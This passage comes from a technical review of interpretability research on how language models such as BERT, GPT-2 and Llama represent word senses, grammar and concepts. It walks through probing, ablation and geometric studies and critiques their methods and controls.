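A more selective test disables only the neurons that distinguish a word's senses. Ait Hou and Hwa looked for neurons whose activity differed strongly between a word's two senses (a Cohen's d above 2), and fewer than 1% qualified. They replaced these neurons' activity at the ambiguous word with its average value, then did the same with equal numbers of neurons that were insensitive to sense or chosen at random. Disabling the sense-selective neurons changed the predictions three to five times as much as disabling the others in models with up to 345 million parameters, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models with 12 to 13 billion.

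In GPT-2, they also measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Disabling the neurons for one sense raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Disabling the neurons for the other sense raised it by 0.55 on that sense's sentences and lowered it by 0.10 on the rest. Disabling random neurons changed perplexity by as much as 0.64, so only the 2.62 rise clearly stands out. The experiment supports the view that GPT-2 uses these neurons to handle senses, but disabling them changed its predictions very little overall.

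Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, study a model without measuring its vectors. They briefly train it on a single altered example, such as "A glam quacks" in place of "A duck quacks", and then check in which other sentences "glam" has become more likely relative to "duck". If the change spreads mostly to sentences about the bird, and less to those about ducking one's head, the model handles the two senses at least partly separately.

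Rozner and Shain give detailed figures for a similar problem, distinguishing the two uses of "-er" in "teacher" and "taller". They scored how often two examples with the same use affected each other more than two with different uses did, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. RoBERTa-large scored 0.89 after training and 0.52 before it. Cosine similarity also scored 0.89 in the best layer but only 0.66 in the last. Distances in a well-chosen layer can therefore separate the two uses as well as the model's behaviour does. In tests on word senses, they again found structure in trained models and none in untrained ones.

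### Comparing the space with a model's word choices

If the distance between words in a model's space affects its behaviour, a model asked to choose related words should choose ones that lie close together. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) tested this in eight decoders with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 5,000 common English nouns and more than 17.5 million trials.

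They gave each model two tasks. In forced choice, the model received a noun and 16 others, and picked the two most closely related to the first. Each noun had 313 trials, across which every other noun appeared once. In free association, the model produced five words in response to a noun, 126 times for each noun. The researchers counted two nouns as behaviourally similar if the model gave similar sets of responses to them. They then subtracted the mean vector from the nouns' hidden states and correlated their cosine similarities with the behavioural similarities.

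| Source of similarity | Average correlation with hidden states |
|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 |
| FastText, a static embedding | 0.20 |
| Free association | 0.18 |
| BERT, last layer | 0.11 |

Forced choice matched the geometry far better than free association. Both tasks produced about 600 responses per noun, but free association allowed any word, so two nouns often had few responses in common and their similarity was hard to estimate. The better match therefore doesn't mean that the two tasks draw on different knowledge.

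Noun vectors best matched the forced-choice results about 30% of the way through the network when the noun appeared in a fixed prompt, such as a question about its meaning. When the researchers averaged a noun's vectors over 50 ordinary sentences, the best match came at about 72%. The choice of text can thus shift the apparent location of meaning by about 40% of the network's depth.

The high correlation between models suggests that they arrange common nouns in much the same way, but some of it may come from the prompts. The correlation was about 0.8 when every model received the same fixed prompt and 0.57 when the vectors came from ordinary sentences.

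Schiekiera and colleagues also tried to predict the hidden-state similarities between held-out nouns. FastText, BERT and the hidden states of the other models together explained 56.9% of the variance on average. Adding the model's own choices in both tasks raised this to 58.7%. A model's behaviour therefore carries a good deal of information about its geometry, but most of that information is common to other models.

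These correlations don't establish that a model picks "cat" for "dog" because the two vectors are close. The closeness and the choice could both result from the same training text. Moving the vectors and repeating the forced choice could distinguish between the two explanations.

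## Whether meaning and grammar occupy separate subspaces

In 2019, Coenen and colleagues showed that the position of a word's vector in BERT reflects the word's sense. Other researchers had shown earlier that year that it also reflects grammar. Coenen and colleagues proposed that sense and grammar occupy separate subspaces. A change in the word's grammatical role could then move the vector along some directions without changing its position along those that represent sense, and vice versa.

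### Reading a parse tree from distances

Linguists often draw a sentence as a dependency tree, in which every word except one is linked to the word it depends on. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Chef" is linked directly to "was", so the tree distance between them is 1. "Store" comes just before "was", but the path between them runs through "to", "ran" and "chef", so their tree distance is 4.

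Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether BERT's vectors contain these distances. Their structural probe is a matrix B that converts each word's vector h into a new vector Bh. The squared distance between words i and j is then

d(i, j)² = |B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|²

Training adjusts B until this number is as close as possible to the tree distance across all pairs of words within each sentence in a collection of parsed newspaper sentences. The same B is used for all sentences. To draw a tree for a new sentence, the program picks the links that join all the words with the smallest total distance.

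| Vectors | Links placed correctly |
|---|---|
| None (each word linked to the next) | 48.9% |
| ELMo's input vectors passed through an untrained network | 59.8% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The untrained network mixes information between words but has learned nothing about language. Its low score suggests that the probe didn't learn to parse by itself. Allowing Bh more than 64 or 128 dimensions didn't improve the results further, so the part of the tree that the probe can find fits in a small subspace.

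### Why squared distance suits a tree

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than ordinary ones but didn't know why. Coenen and colleagues explained this geometrically. In "She gave him books", the words "she", "him" and "books" attach to "gave", so each is one link from "gave" and two links from either of the others.

Ordinary distances can't reproduce this tree. If "she" and "him" are each 1 unit from "gave" and 2 units from each other, "gave" must be at the midpoint between them. For the same reason, "gave" must also be at the midpoint between "she" and "books". "Him" and "books" would then be at the same point, although they are 2 units apart in the tree.

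With squared distances, each link in the tree can be a step of length 1 at right angles to all the other links. "Gave" goes at (0, 0, 0), "she" at (1, 0, 0), "him" at (0, 1, 0) and "books" at (0, 0, 1). The squared distance is 1 from "gave" to each other word and 1 + 1 = 2 between any two of those words, as in the tree. In "She gave him old books", "old" would be another perpendicular step from "books", at a squared distance of 3 from "she". This works for any tree because, by Pythagoras's theorem, m perpendicular steps give a squared distance of m. A tree of n words needs n − 1 dimensions.

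The steps don't have to be exactly perpendicular, because random directions in a large space nearly are. Suppose each step is a random vector with d coordinates, drawn from a bell curve with variance 1/d. The difference between two words m links apart is a sum of m such steps, so each of its coordinates has variance m/d. The square of such a coordinate has mean m/d and variance 2(m/d)². Adding up all d coordinates gives a squared distance with

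mean = m, standard deviation = m√(2/d)

Coenen and colleagues give the standard deviation as √(m/2k), which doesn't follow from their construction. For words 4 links apart, the correct standard deviation is 0.18 in 1,024 dimensions and 0.71 in 64. A network could therefore build an approximate tree by giving each word the vector of the word it depends on plus a random step, without computing the whole layout in advance.

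This explains why squared distance is a natural choice, but it doesn't show that BERT builds trees this way. In BERT-large, the average squared length of a link ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the grammatical relation, whereas every link in the ideal tree has length 1.

### Is the grammar subspace only about grammar?

A probe trained on ordinary sentences can use meaning to guess the grammar. Similarly, a person who sees the words "chef", "cooked" and "soup" can guess from their meanings how they connect. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) removed these clues by replacing many of the words in test sentences with invented words of the same grammatical form, which left the correct syntax trees unchanged.

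"Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?" (Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) took probes trained on normal sentences and tested them on grammatical sentences made of nonsense words. It scored the structural probe by the rank correlation between predicted and true distances between words in the parse tree, and compared it with a baseline that always guesses the most common tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 on normal sentences to 0.037 on nonsense ones, a drop of 53%, and RoBERTa's fell by 77%. GPT-2 did worse than a baseline that links each word to the next. On a second probe, trained to predict the links themselves, BERT still beat a baseline of static embeddings and word positions by 20.4 percentage points.

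Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes rely partly on meaning, but they don't claim that BERT lacks grammar. Part of the drop in performance on invented words may have other causes, because the probes had never seen such words in training and BERT probably splits many of them into fragments.

The probes also rely on word order. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on BERT-large and the decoders Llama 2 and Mistral. In simple test sentences, accuracy fell by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the verb came three words after its subject. Accuracy also fell for links deep in the tree. Word predictability made little difference, which is compatible with the results for invented words, since a surprising word is still one the model was trained on.

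### The search for a sense subspace

Coenen and colleagues trained a similar matrix for word senses. Their loss, the quantity that training reduces, is roughly

loss = average cosine between different senses − average cosine between uses of the same sense

Without a limit, the matrix mostly pushed senses that were already far apart even further apart. The researchers therefore capped the change that counted at 0.1 from each starting average. If different senses began with an average cosine of 0.6, for example, lowering a pair's cosine to 0.5 would reduce the loss, but lowering it further would bring no extra benefit.

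They then repeated the centroid test for word senses on BERT-base's final layer, using matrices with different numbers of output dimensions. As a control, they ran the test with random matrices of the same shapes.

| Dimensions | Trained matrix | Random matrix | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 71.26 | 70.74 | 0.52 |
| 512 | 71.52 | 70.51 | 1.01 |
| 256 | 71.29 | 69.92 | 1.37 |
| 128 | 71.21 | 69.56 | 1.65 |
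| 64 | 70.19 | 68.00 | 2.19 |
| 32 | 68.01 | 64.62 | 3.39 |
| 16 | 65.34 | 61.01 | 4.33 |

The trained matrix could discard five-sixths of the dimensions without falling below the original vectors' score of 71.1. This is weak evidence that sense occupies a small subspace, because a random matrix with 128 dimensions lost only 1.5 points and kept about three-quarters of the original vectors' lead over always guessing the most common sense (64.8).

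Random matrices do well because they roughly preserve the angles between vectors. With 128 dimensions, they typically change a cosine by about 0.09 or less. Almost any large enough random projection will therefore give similar results to the full space, so a good score in 128 dimensions doesn't show that those dimensions are special. Removing them and testing the rest would be more informative. If the remaining 640 dimensions still predicted senses well, the information would not be confined to the small subspace.

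The trained matrix's advantage grows as the number of dimensions shrinks, so some directions are more useful than others for distinguishing word senses. The table may understate this advantage, because every method gives the same answer for words that have only one sense in the training data or don't appear there. But with 16 dimensions, even the trained matrix barely beats guessing each word's most frequent sense.

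A random matrix roughly preserves angles, so it wouldn't be expected to match the trained matrix's larger gains in earlier layers. Those gains are better evidence that training found directions that matter for word sense, perhaps by discarding differences in spelling and position that dominate the original distances. They don't show that those directions are separate from the ones that encode grammar.

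Coenen and colleagues also applied the matrix in their test of joined sentences. When each sentence stood alone, the matrix raised the average ratio of a word's cosine with the correct sense centroid to its cosine with the wrong one from 1.43 to 1.88. But the share of words closer to the wrong centroid fell only from 2.43% to 2.27%. The matrix mainly widened the gap for words that were already closer to the correct centroid.

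### Are the two subspaces at right angles?

To test whether meaning and grammar occupy separate subspaces, Coenen and colleagues compared their sense probe, A, with Hewitt and Manning's grammar probe, B. Each row of a probe matrix is a direction in BERT's vector space, so the entries of ABᵀ are the dot products of every direction in A with every direction in B. If the two subspaces are at right angles, all these dot products are 0.

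Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches space in different directions. The singular values of the product fell to zero faster than those of A or B alone. Coenen and colleagues took this as a sign that the probes are orthogonal (at right angles to each other).

But the same thing can happen when two probes read the same directions. If a probe has singular values of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, multiplying it by its own transpose gives singular values of 1, 0.25 and 0.01. These also fall faster, although the two subspaces are identical.

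Coenen and colleagues found the same fast fall in a second product, AᵀB. With the probes written as above, this product compares their outputs, not the input directions they use. The orientation of a probe's outputs is arbitrary, because rotating them all together changes no distance or angle. The fast fall could therefore result from multiplying two matrices.

A proper control would compare the product with the product of two sense probes trained from different random starts, and with the product of randomly oriented probes. The random probes would show how much separation to expect by chance, since unrelated subspaces are nearly at right angles in a high-dimensional space. On average, a random direction in 768 dimensions has 64/768, or about 8%, of its squared length inside a given 64-dimensional subspace.

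Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, offer better evidence. They trained probes for several tasks at once on BERT-large. All the probes share one rotation of the space, and each learns its own weight for every rotated coordinate. Most weights fall to zero, so one can count the coordinates that two tasks both use.

For grammar, the probe predicted distances between words in a sentence's syntax tree. For word meaning, it predicted distances in WordNet's tree of categories, where "dog" lies under "animal". Other probes predicted how far apart words are in the sentence, or distances in randomly generated trees. The table gives the results for layer 16, along with the overlap expected if each task's coordinates were chosen at random from the 1,024 available.

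| Tasks and number of coordinates used | Shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar (126) and word meaning (131) | 0 | 16 |
| Grammar (126) and position (70) | 23 | 9 |
| Word meaning (131) and position (70) | 7 | 9 |
| Grammar (126) and random trees (262) | 30 | 32 |
| Word meaning (131) and random trees (262) | 19 | 34 |

Grammar and word meaning share no coordinates. The method doesn't force this result, since grammar overlaps with random trees about as much as chance predicts. It overlaps more with position, which fits Diego-Simón and colleagues' finding that structural probes rely on word order. Grammar and word meaning were also separate in layer 6, less clearly separate in the first layer, and barely separate in the last. The best evidence for separation comes from a different layer and a different model than the sense probe's table, which uses the last layer of BERT-base.

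The meaning task also barely tests word senses. Limisiewicz and Mareček looked up each word by its dictionary form and part of speech, so the noun "bank" has the same place in the WordNet tree whether the sentence is about money or a river. They warn that other annotations of grammar and vocabulary might produce an overlap between the subspaces.

### Small subspaces for grammatical categories

Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, looked for the smallest subspace that is sufficient for a grammatical task. They projected the vectors onto d dimensions, trained a small neural network on the result, and looked for the lowest d that came within 5 percentage points of the best accuracy. As a control, they used arbitrary labels in place of the grammatical ones. These are the results for layer 8 of BERT-base:

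| Task | Grammatical labels | Arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88% with 7 dimensions | 75% with 256 |
| Type of link between two words | 90% with 5 | 25% with 64 |
| Which word another attaches to | 81% with 13 | 71% with 12 |

For the first two tasks, arbitrary labels needed far more dimensions, so the small subspaces can't be a side effect of the method. The control fails for the third task, and Hernandez and Andreas suspect that the arbitrary version of that task was too easy.

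They also tested whether BERT uses these subspaces. In sentences such as "The author that the senators hurt is okay", they masked either the subject or the main verb. They then removed a few dimensions from BERT's last-layer vector at the masked position and had BERT predict the missing word.

Removing four dimensions that distinguish kinds of noun made BERT worse at choosing between "author" and "authors", but hardly affected its choice of verb. Removing three dimensions that distinguish forms of verb made it worse at choosing verbs, but hardly affected its choice of noun. BERT still predicted the right part of speech. Without the noun dimensions, the probability it gave to nouns in the subject position fell only from 0.85 to 0.82.

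Each removal serves as a control for the other, so together they are good evidence that BERT's predictions depend on separate directions for nouns and verbs. Removing every direction from which a linear classifier can predict the category had a stronger effect, so BERT also uses information outside those three or four dimensions. Hernandez and Andreas didn't test a subspace for word senses. The choice between "author" and "authors" also changes how many people the sentence is about, so even this distinction isn't purely grammatical.

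### Sentence meaning and grammar in decoders

More recent studies have compared whole sentences. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied DeepSeek-V3, a decoder with 671 billion parameters. They started with about 2,000 short English sentences, such as "We must carefully observe the rules". For each, they collected other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, such as "We can barely see the stars". They also collected a paraphrase of each original sentence and translations of it into six languages.

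The average vector of the sentences with matching grammar is the grammar centroid, S. The differences in meaning should largely cancel out. The average over the translations is the meaning centroid. To remove grammar from a sentence's vector X, the researchers subtracted the part of X that points along S:

X − (X·S / |S|²) S

They removed meaning in the same way. To measure the effect, they compared the nearest neighbours within one set of sentences with those within a set of partner sentences, which shared either their grammar or their meaning. Removing meaning barely changed the match between sentences with the same grammar. Removing grammar noticeably weakened the match between paraphrases, especially in the middle layers, and weakened it more than removing the centroid of an unrelated grammatical pattern did. By this measure, grammar is largely independent of meaning, but not vice versa.

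Two further tests gave a different result. One used a linear classifier to identify the sequence of parts of speech in a sentence. The other measured whether a sentence's paraphrase was among the three candidates with the highest cosine similarity to it. Each figure is for the best layer.

| Part removed | Grammar identified | Paraphrase found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| Meaning | 85% | 66% |
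| Grammar | 10% | 90% |
| An unrelated meaning | 85% | 83% |
| An unrelated grammar | 81% | 85% |

Here the separation works in both directions, and removing grammar even makes paraphrases easier to find, perhaps because sentences that share only their grammar no longer look like possible matches. The neighbour measure is stricter because it compares relations among different sentences, which may depend on grammar even when a sentence stays close to its own paraphrase.

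After the meaning centroid is removed, the program still finds 66% of the paraphrases, so a good deal of meaning remains. The unchanged grammar score therefore doesn't prove that grammar would survive if all the meaning were removed. Together, the two centroids account for at most about 40% of the vectors' squared length in the middle layers. Acevedo and colleagues found qualitatively similar results in Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B.

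Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained a transformation that splits a sentence's vector into a grammar part, a meaning part and a remainder. They compared three kinds. The most restricted only sorts the existing coordinates into groups, another can rotate the space, and the most flexible can also stretch and skew it. Training brought paraphrases together in the meaning part and sentences with the same structure together in the grammar part.

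The study tested the result on new sentences by searching each part for the closest match. If a is the proportion of matches found in the correct part and b is the proportion found in the other, the separation score is (a − b) / a. A score of 0 means the two parts do equally well, and 1 means only the correct part works. The study's main language table covers one decoder, which is called Pythia-410M in the caption and GPT-2 XL in the text.

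| Transformation | Separation for grammar | Separation for meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting coordinates | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Rotation | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Flexible linear map | 0.94 | 0.66 |

The low scores for sorting show that most individual coordinates carry information about both meaning and grammar. The rotation is the closest test of the 2019 claim, because the subspaces it finds are at right angles in the original space. The rotation separates meaning as well as the flexible map does, and grammar almost as well.

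The meaning score is less convincing than the grammar score because paraphrases often share words with the original sentence, so the score may partly measure shared vocabulary. Saha and colleagues showed that random labels produce no separation, but they ran that control on an image model, not a language model. They also did not remove either part and check how the language models' predictions changed. The results therefore show that a researcher can separate the two kinds of information, but not that the models process them separately.

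None of these later studies tests whether a word's senses and its grammar occupy different subspaces. A direct test would remove the grammar subspace from BERT's vectors and repeat the centroid test for senses, then remove the sense subspace and repeat the structural probe. Removing random subspaces of the same size would show how large a drop in performance to expect by chance.

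## Regions and directions as two accounts of how concepts are laid out

The plots of "die" and "bank" suggest that a concept is a region where related sentences cluster. Word2vec's analogies, such as the step from "big" to "biggest", suggest that a concept is a direction. Researchers often hold both views, but either can be true without the other.

A square sheet of paper covered evenly with dots can represent a set of sentences, one per dot. If the sentences about maths fill a small disc in the middle and appear nowhere else, maths has a region but no direction, because any straight line across the disc enters it and then leaves it. If maths sentences appear all over the sheet but become more common towards the right, maths has a direction. It has no region in this case, because other sentences outnumber the maths sentences everywhere. The table gives the share of maths sentences at five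 points on a line through the centre.

| | Far left | Left | Centre | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region without a direction | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Direction without a region | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

### A neuron with three meanings

Six of the seven researchers who made the plot of "die" later tested whether single coordinates of BERT's vectors stand for concepts. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, Wikipedia and online novels. For each sentence they kept only the last-layer vector of a marker that BERT adds to the start of every text. They call each of the vector's 768 coordinates a neuron. To find out what a neuron encodes, they sorted the sentences by its value and read the ten with the highest values.

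The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 differed between collections of text. In Quora questions, they were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described someone pulling an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher who looked at only one of these collections would have reached a clear but mistaken conclusion about the neuron.

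Bolukbasi and colleagues then read sets of ten sentences, with two annotators per set. The annotators knew which collection a set came from, but not whether it was a top ten or a random sample.

| How the ten sentences were selected | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest values on a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Furthest along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
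| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, even though there is no reason to expect a random direction to match a concept. A pattern in the top ten is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents anything.

### Where the patterns come from

Part of the explanation is that each collection of text occupies its own region of the space. A linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's collection from its vector. The ten Quora questions furthest along a direction therefore lie far from the ten furthest sentences in the novels, and the two sets may not share a topic.

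Sentences that are close together in the model's space also tend to be alike, so if those at the far end of a direction come from one small neighbourhood, they will have something in common even if the direction means nothing. To check this, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the similarities among the sentences at the far end with the similarities between those sentences and their nearest neighbours in the full space. The overlap between the two distributions, where 1 is complete overlap, was 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference supports the idea that neighbourhoods contribute to the patterns, but both overlaps are too small to show that they are the main cause.

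A few unusual sentences also recurred. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most remote 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of top-ten places. The illusion persisted after the researchers removed these outliers. Annotators may also have seen patterns that weren't there, since the most generous annotator recorded 1.6 patterns per direction and the strictest recorded 0.56.

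### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

The researchers distinguish three ways in which BERT might arrange a concept:

- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving that way leads to more sentences about, say, maths.
- A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the part of the space that one kind of text occupies.
- A local concept has a neighbourhood but no direction, like the disc on the sheet of paper.

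One study looked for directions in four collections of text, using words as stand-ins for concepts. It divided each collection into five equal groups by a neuron's value, then checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Only 2 of the 120 possible orders are steady, so this would happen by chance 1.7% of the time in any one collection. Across 915 common words and all the neurons, 23% to 30% of word–neuron pairs showed a steady change in any one collection, but only 1.9% did in all four.

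That small figure is still some evidence of global directions. In 1.6% of pairs, the word's frequency changed the same way in all four collections, compared with the roughly 0.06% expected from their individual rates if the collections were unrelated. But the words that changed steadily for the most neurons are nearly all grammatical, such as "can", "is" and "that", and only "god" in the top 20 names a topic. The test also covers only single coordinates, so it would miss a maths direction that combines many of them.

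### The linear representation hypothesis

The direction account is now known as the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and others, which proposed that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. The number of new papers using the phrase rose from two in 2022 to 447 in 2025.

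The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis holds that every concept a network uses is a direction, and several counterexamples contradict it. There is plenty of support for the weak version, that some concepts are directions, including directions for sentiment, truthfulness, political outlook and the latitude and longitude of places. But no experiment could refute the weak version, because any concept without a direction can count as an exception. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), the evidence overwhelmingly favours concept directions, but a direction estimated from limited examples may also pick up other concepts that often occur with the intended one.

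The word "linear" causes some of the confusion. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) separates two of its meanings: that a flat boundary can divide the classes, and that a change of class always moves a vector in the same direction. Suppose "king" is at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 2), "actor" at (0, 3) and "actress" at (1, −1). A probe can read gender from the first coordinate, which is 0 for the male words and 1 for the female ones. But the step from "king" to "queen" is (1, 2), while the step from "actor" to "actress" is (1, −4), so no single step turns both male words into their female counterparts. Adding the "king"-to-"queen" step to "actor" gives (1, 5), which is closer to "queen" than to "actress".

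To make the hypothesis testable, Lee and colleagues propose that researchers name the model, the layer, the concept and the texts. In that setting, a concept is linearly represented if, for some weights W and constant b, Wh + b predicts it from the hidden state h with an average error below a preset limit. A concept can meet this definition even if the model does not use it.

The exact definition of a concept can decide a probe's result. In a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished black discs from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy. When the probes instead distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's, accuracy reached 99%. The choice of texts can matter just as much, as in the case of neuron 221. The existing proofs that training encourages linear directions apply only to the last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest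 directions in the middle layers.

### Days on a circle

Some concepts, such as the days of the week, do not fit on a line, which would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends even though Monday follows Sunday. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days in a circle and the months in another. If the days are evenly spaced, adding two days means a turn of about 103 degrees from any starting day. The paper also reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for such sums, and that positions on the circle reflect continuous time.

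Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the claim about continuous time. They averaged Llama-3.1-8B's vectors for each day of the week and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. At layer 2, they moved a day's vector along the curve in equal steps. The output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days, as if the model had seven separate states. At layer 28, the output changed more smoothly, which they attribute to that layer being close to the output.

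In this model, the days of the week occupy regions around the circle, while time of day varies along a direction outside the circle's plane. Adding a clock time to a sentence shifted the day's vector around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of a similar size. When a prompt called for an hour, pushing the vector halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along the time-of-day direction, towards early or late, changed it by one to two hours.

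Gupta and colleagues also looked at 32,799 web excerpts that ended in a weekday. The vectors for each day seemed to extend into the gaps between days. The researchers put each of the seven days into every excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven resulting vectors from each one. The scatter within a day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, leaving seven distinct groups. Most of the apparent spread had come from the preceding words, which shifted the vectors for all seven days together.

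Days are discrete, so the result may not apply to continuous concepts such as colour. It is also uncertain whether the model uses the circle to do sums. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Feucht and others showing that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using that circle to calculate.

### Describing a vector by its region

Sparse autoencoders apply the direction account, because one dictionary of directions serves the whole space. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, developed an alternative based on regions, using a statistical method called a mixture of factor analysers. It describes a vector x as

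x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz

Here μₖ is the centroid of region k, Wₖ holds ten directions specific to that region, and z gives the distance along each. The program treats each region as a bell-shaped cloud and assigns x to the region most likely to have produced it, which may not be the one with the nearest centroid. Suppose two equally common regions lie along a line, one centred at 0 with standard deviation 1 and the other centred at 10 with standard deviation 5. A point at 4 is nearer to the centre of the first region, but the second is about 290 times as likely to have produced it.

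The researchers trained the method on vectors from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with 1,000 to 32,000 regions. Some regions were broad. One covered genres of fiction, and its directions separated fantasy, television series and detective stories. Others were narrow, such as one for the word "National", with directions for sports leagues, committees and historic registers. As the number of regions grew, Gemma's became mainly narrow, while Llama's stayed mostly broad. As with k-means, these regions need not be clusters with gaps between them.

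In a comparison using 50 vectors per method, the interpretable parts made up 96% of the length of the regional descriptions and 29% of the length of the sparse autoencoders' descriptions. However, a language model judged the autoencoder features by whether a published description fitted the text, while people judged the regional offsets by whether the vector's nearest neighbours shared something that distant points lacked. The second test may be easier, because neighbours in BERT readily share a pattern. The percentages also exclude whatever part of the vector a description leaves out.

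Intervention tests allow a fairer comparison. They change the part of a vector that supposedly holds one piece of information, then check whether the model's answer changes accordingly. The table gives the accuracy of methods tested on Gemma, including DAS, which uses labelled examples to find a single subspace that applies across the whole space.

| Information to isolate | Sparse autoencoder | Regions | DAS |
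|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Position of the answer in a multiple-choice question | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |

Regions scored higher than the sparse autoencoder on all four tasks, in Llama as well. DAS won three of the four in both models, so a global subspace works better for most of these tasks when labels are available. Using only the centroids hardly affected the three geographical scores but cut the multiple-choice score from 80 to 39. Geographical facts therefore depend mostly on the region, while the position of a multiple-choice answer depends on the offset within the region.

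Shafran and colleagues also steered the models' writing by moving a vector towards a region's centroid. The resulting text was usually more fluent and closer to the intended concept than text produced by adding an autoencoder direction. A supervised direction method and ordinary prompting both did better still.

### How much space a meaning takes up

A direction or a centroid doesn't show how widely the different wordings of an idea spread. *Meaning Contracts* (Godoy Ortiz, 2026) measured this spread in small versions of four decoders: Pythia, Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 4. It used 1,200 sentences expressing 40 meanings in five languages. The sentences for "hot" include "The object is hot", its translations, and freer wordings such as "You would burn yourself on it".

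Godoy Ortiz checked whether sentences with the same meaning were closer together than sentences about related meanings, such as hot and cold, and whether those were closer than sentences from different domains. With ordinary cosine similarity, this order held in only two layers of Gemma and in no layer of the other models, because the sentences clustered mainly by language. Removing the five strongest directions (eight in Pythia) produced the order in 19% to 76% of layers, depending on the model. It also made sentences easier to match across languages. Halfway through Qwen, the nearest of 40 candidates had the right meaning 73% of the time, up from 35%.

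Mahalanobis distance gives a contrary order. It divides the squared difference along each direction by the variance λ in that direction:

d(x, y)² = Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² / λᵢ

Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to differences in directions where sentences vary little. For example, suppose the variances in two directions are 100 and 1, two wordings of one meaning differ by (2, 3), and two sentences with different meanings differ by (10, 1). The ordinary distances are 3.6 and 10.0, but the Mahalanobis distances are 3.0 and 1.4. By the Mahalanobis measure, exact translations were still closest, but free wordings of the same meaning were further apart than sentences with different meanings. This order appeared in 84% to 100% of layers.

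Godoy Ortiz concludes that each meaning has a tight core surrounded by wide variation in wording. The evidence is stronger for the core than for the variation around it. When the variances came from separate sentences, translations stayed closest in all 92 versions of the test, but the full order held in only 41. Shared wording may also contribute to that order, since "The object is hot" and "The object is cold" differ in only one word.

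A second test used 3,840 sentences in which phrases became more specific step by step, from "report" to "audit report" to "environmental audit report". Control phrases became longer without narrowing the meaning as much, as in "written dated report". Native speakers agreed with the intended difference in 179 of 180 comparisons. Each phrase appeared in 16 sentences. In 97% to 100% of layers, the 16 vectors for a phrase drew closer together for the more specific phrases than for the controls. The average difference in the volume the vectors occupied is equivalent to roughly 11% to 16% less variance in each of the 15 directions along which 16 points can vary. The more specific phrases also moved further from the original phrase. Godoy Ortiz did not alter the vectors, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models use this difference in spread.

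### Hierarchies from word counts

A hierarchy of categories can produce both regions and directions. Birds and fish, for example, can occupy different regions, with a direction that separates them. Park and others proposed that a model represents a narrower concept as its parent concept plus a step perpendicular to the parent. Changing "bird" to "fish" would then leave the "animal" part unchanged. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, show that word co-occurrence counts alone can produce nearly the same arrangement.

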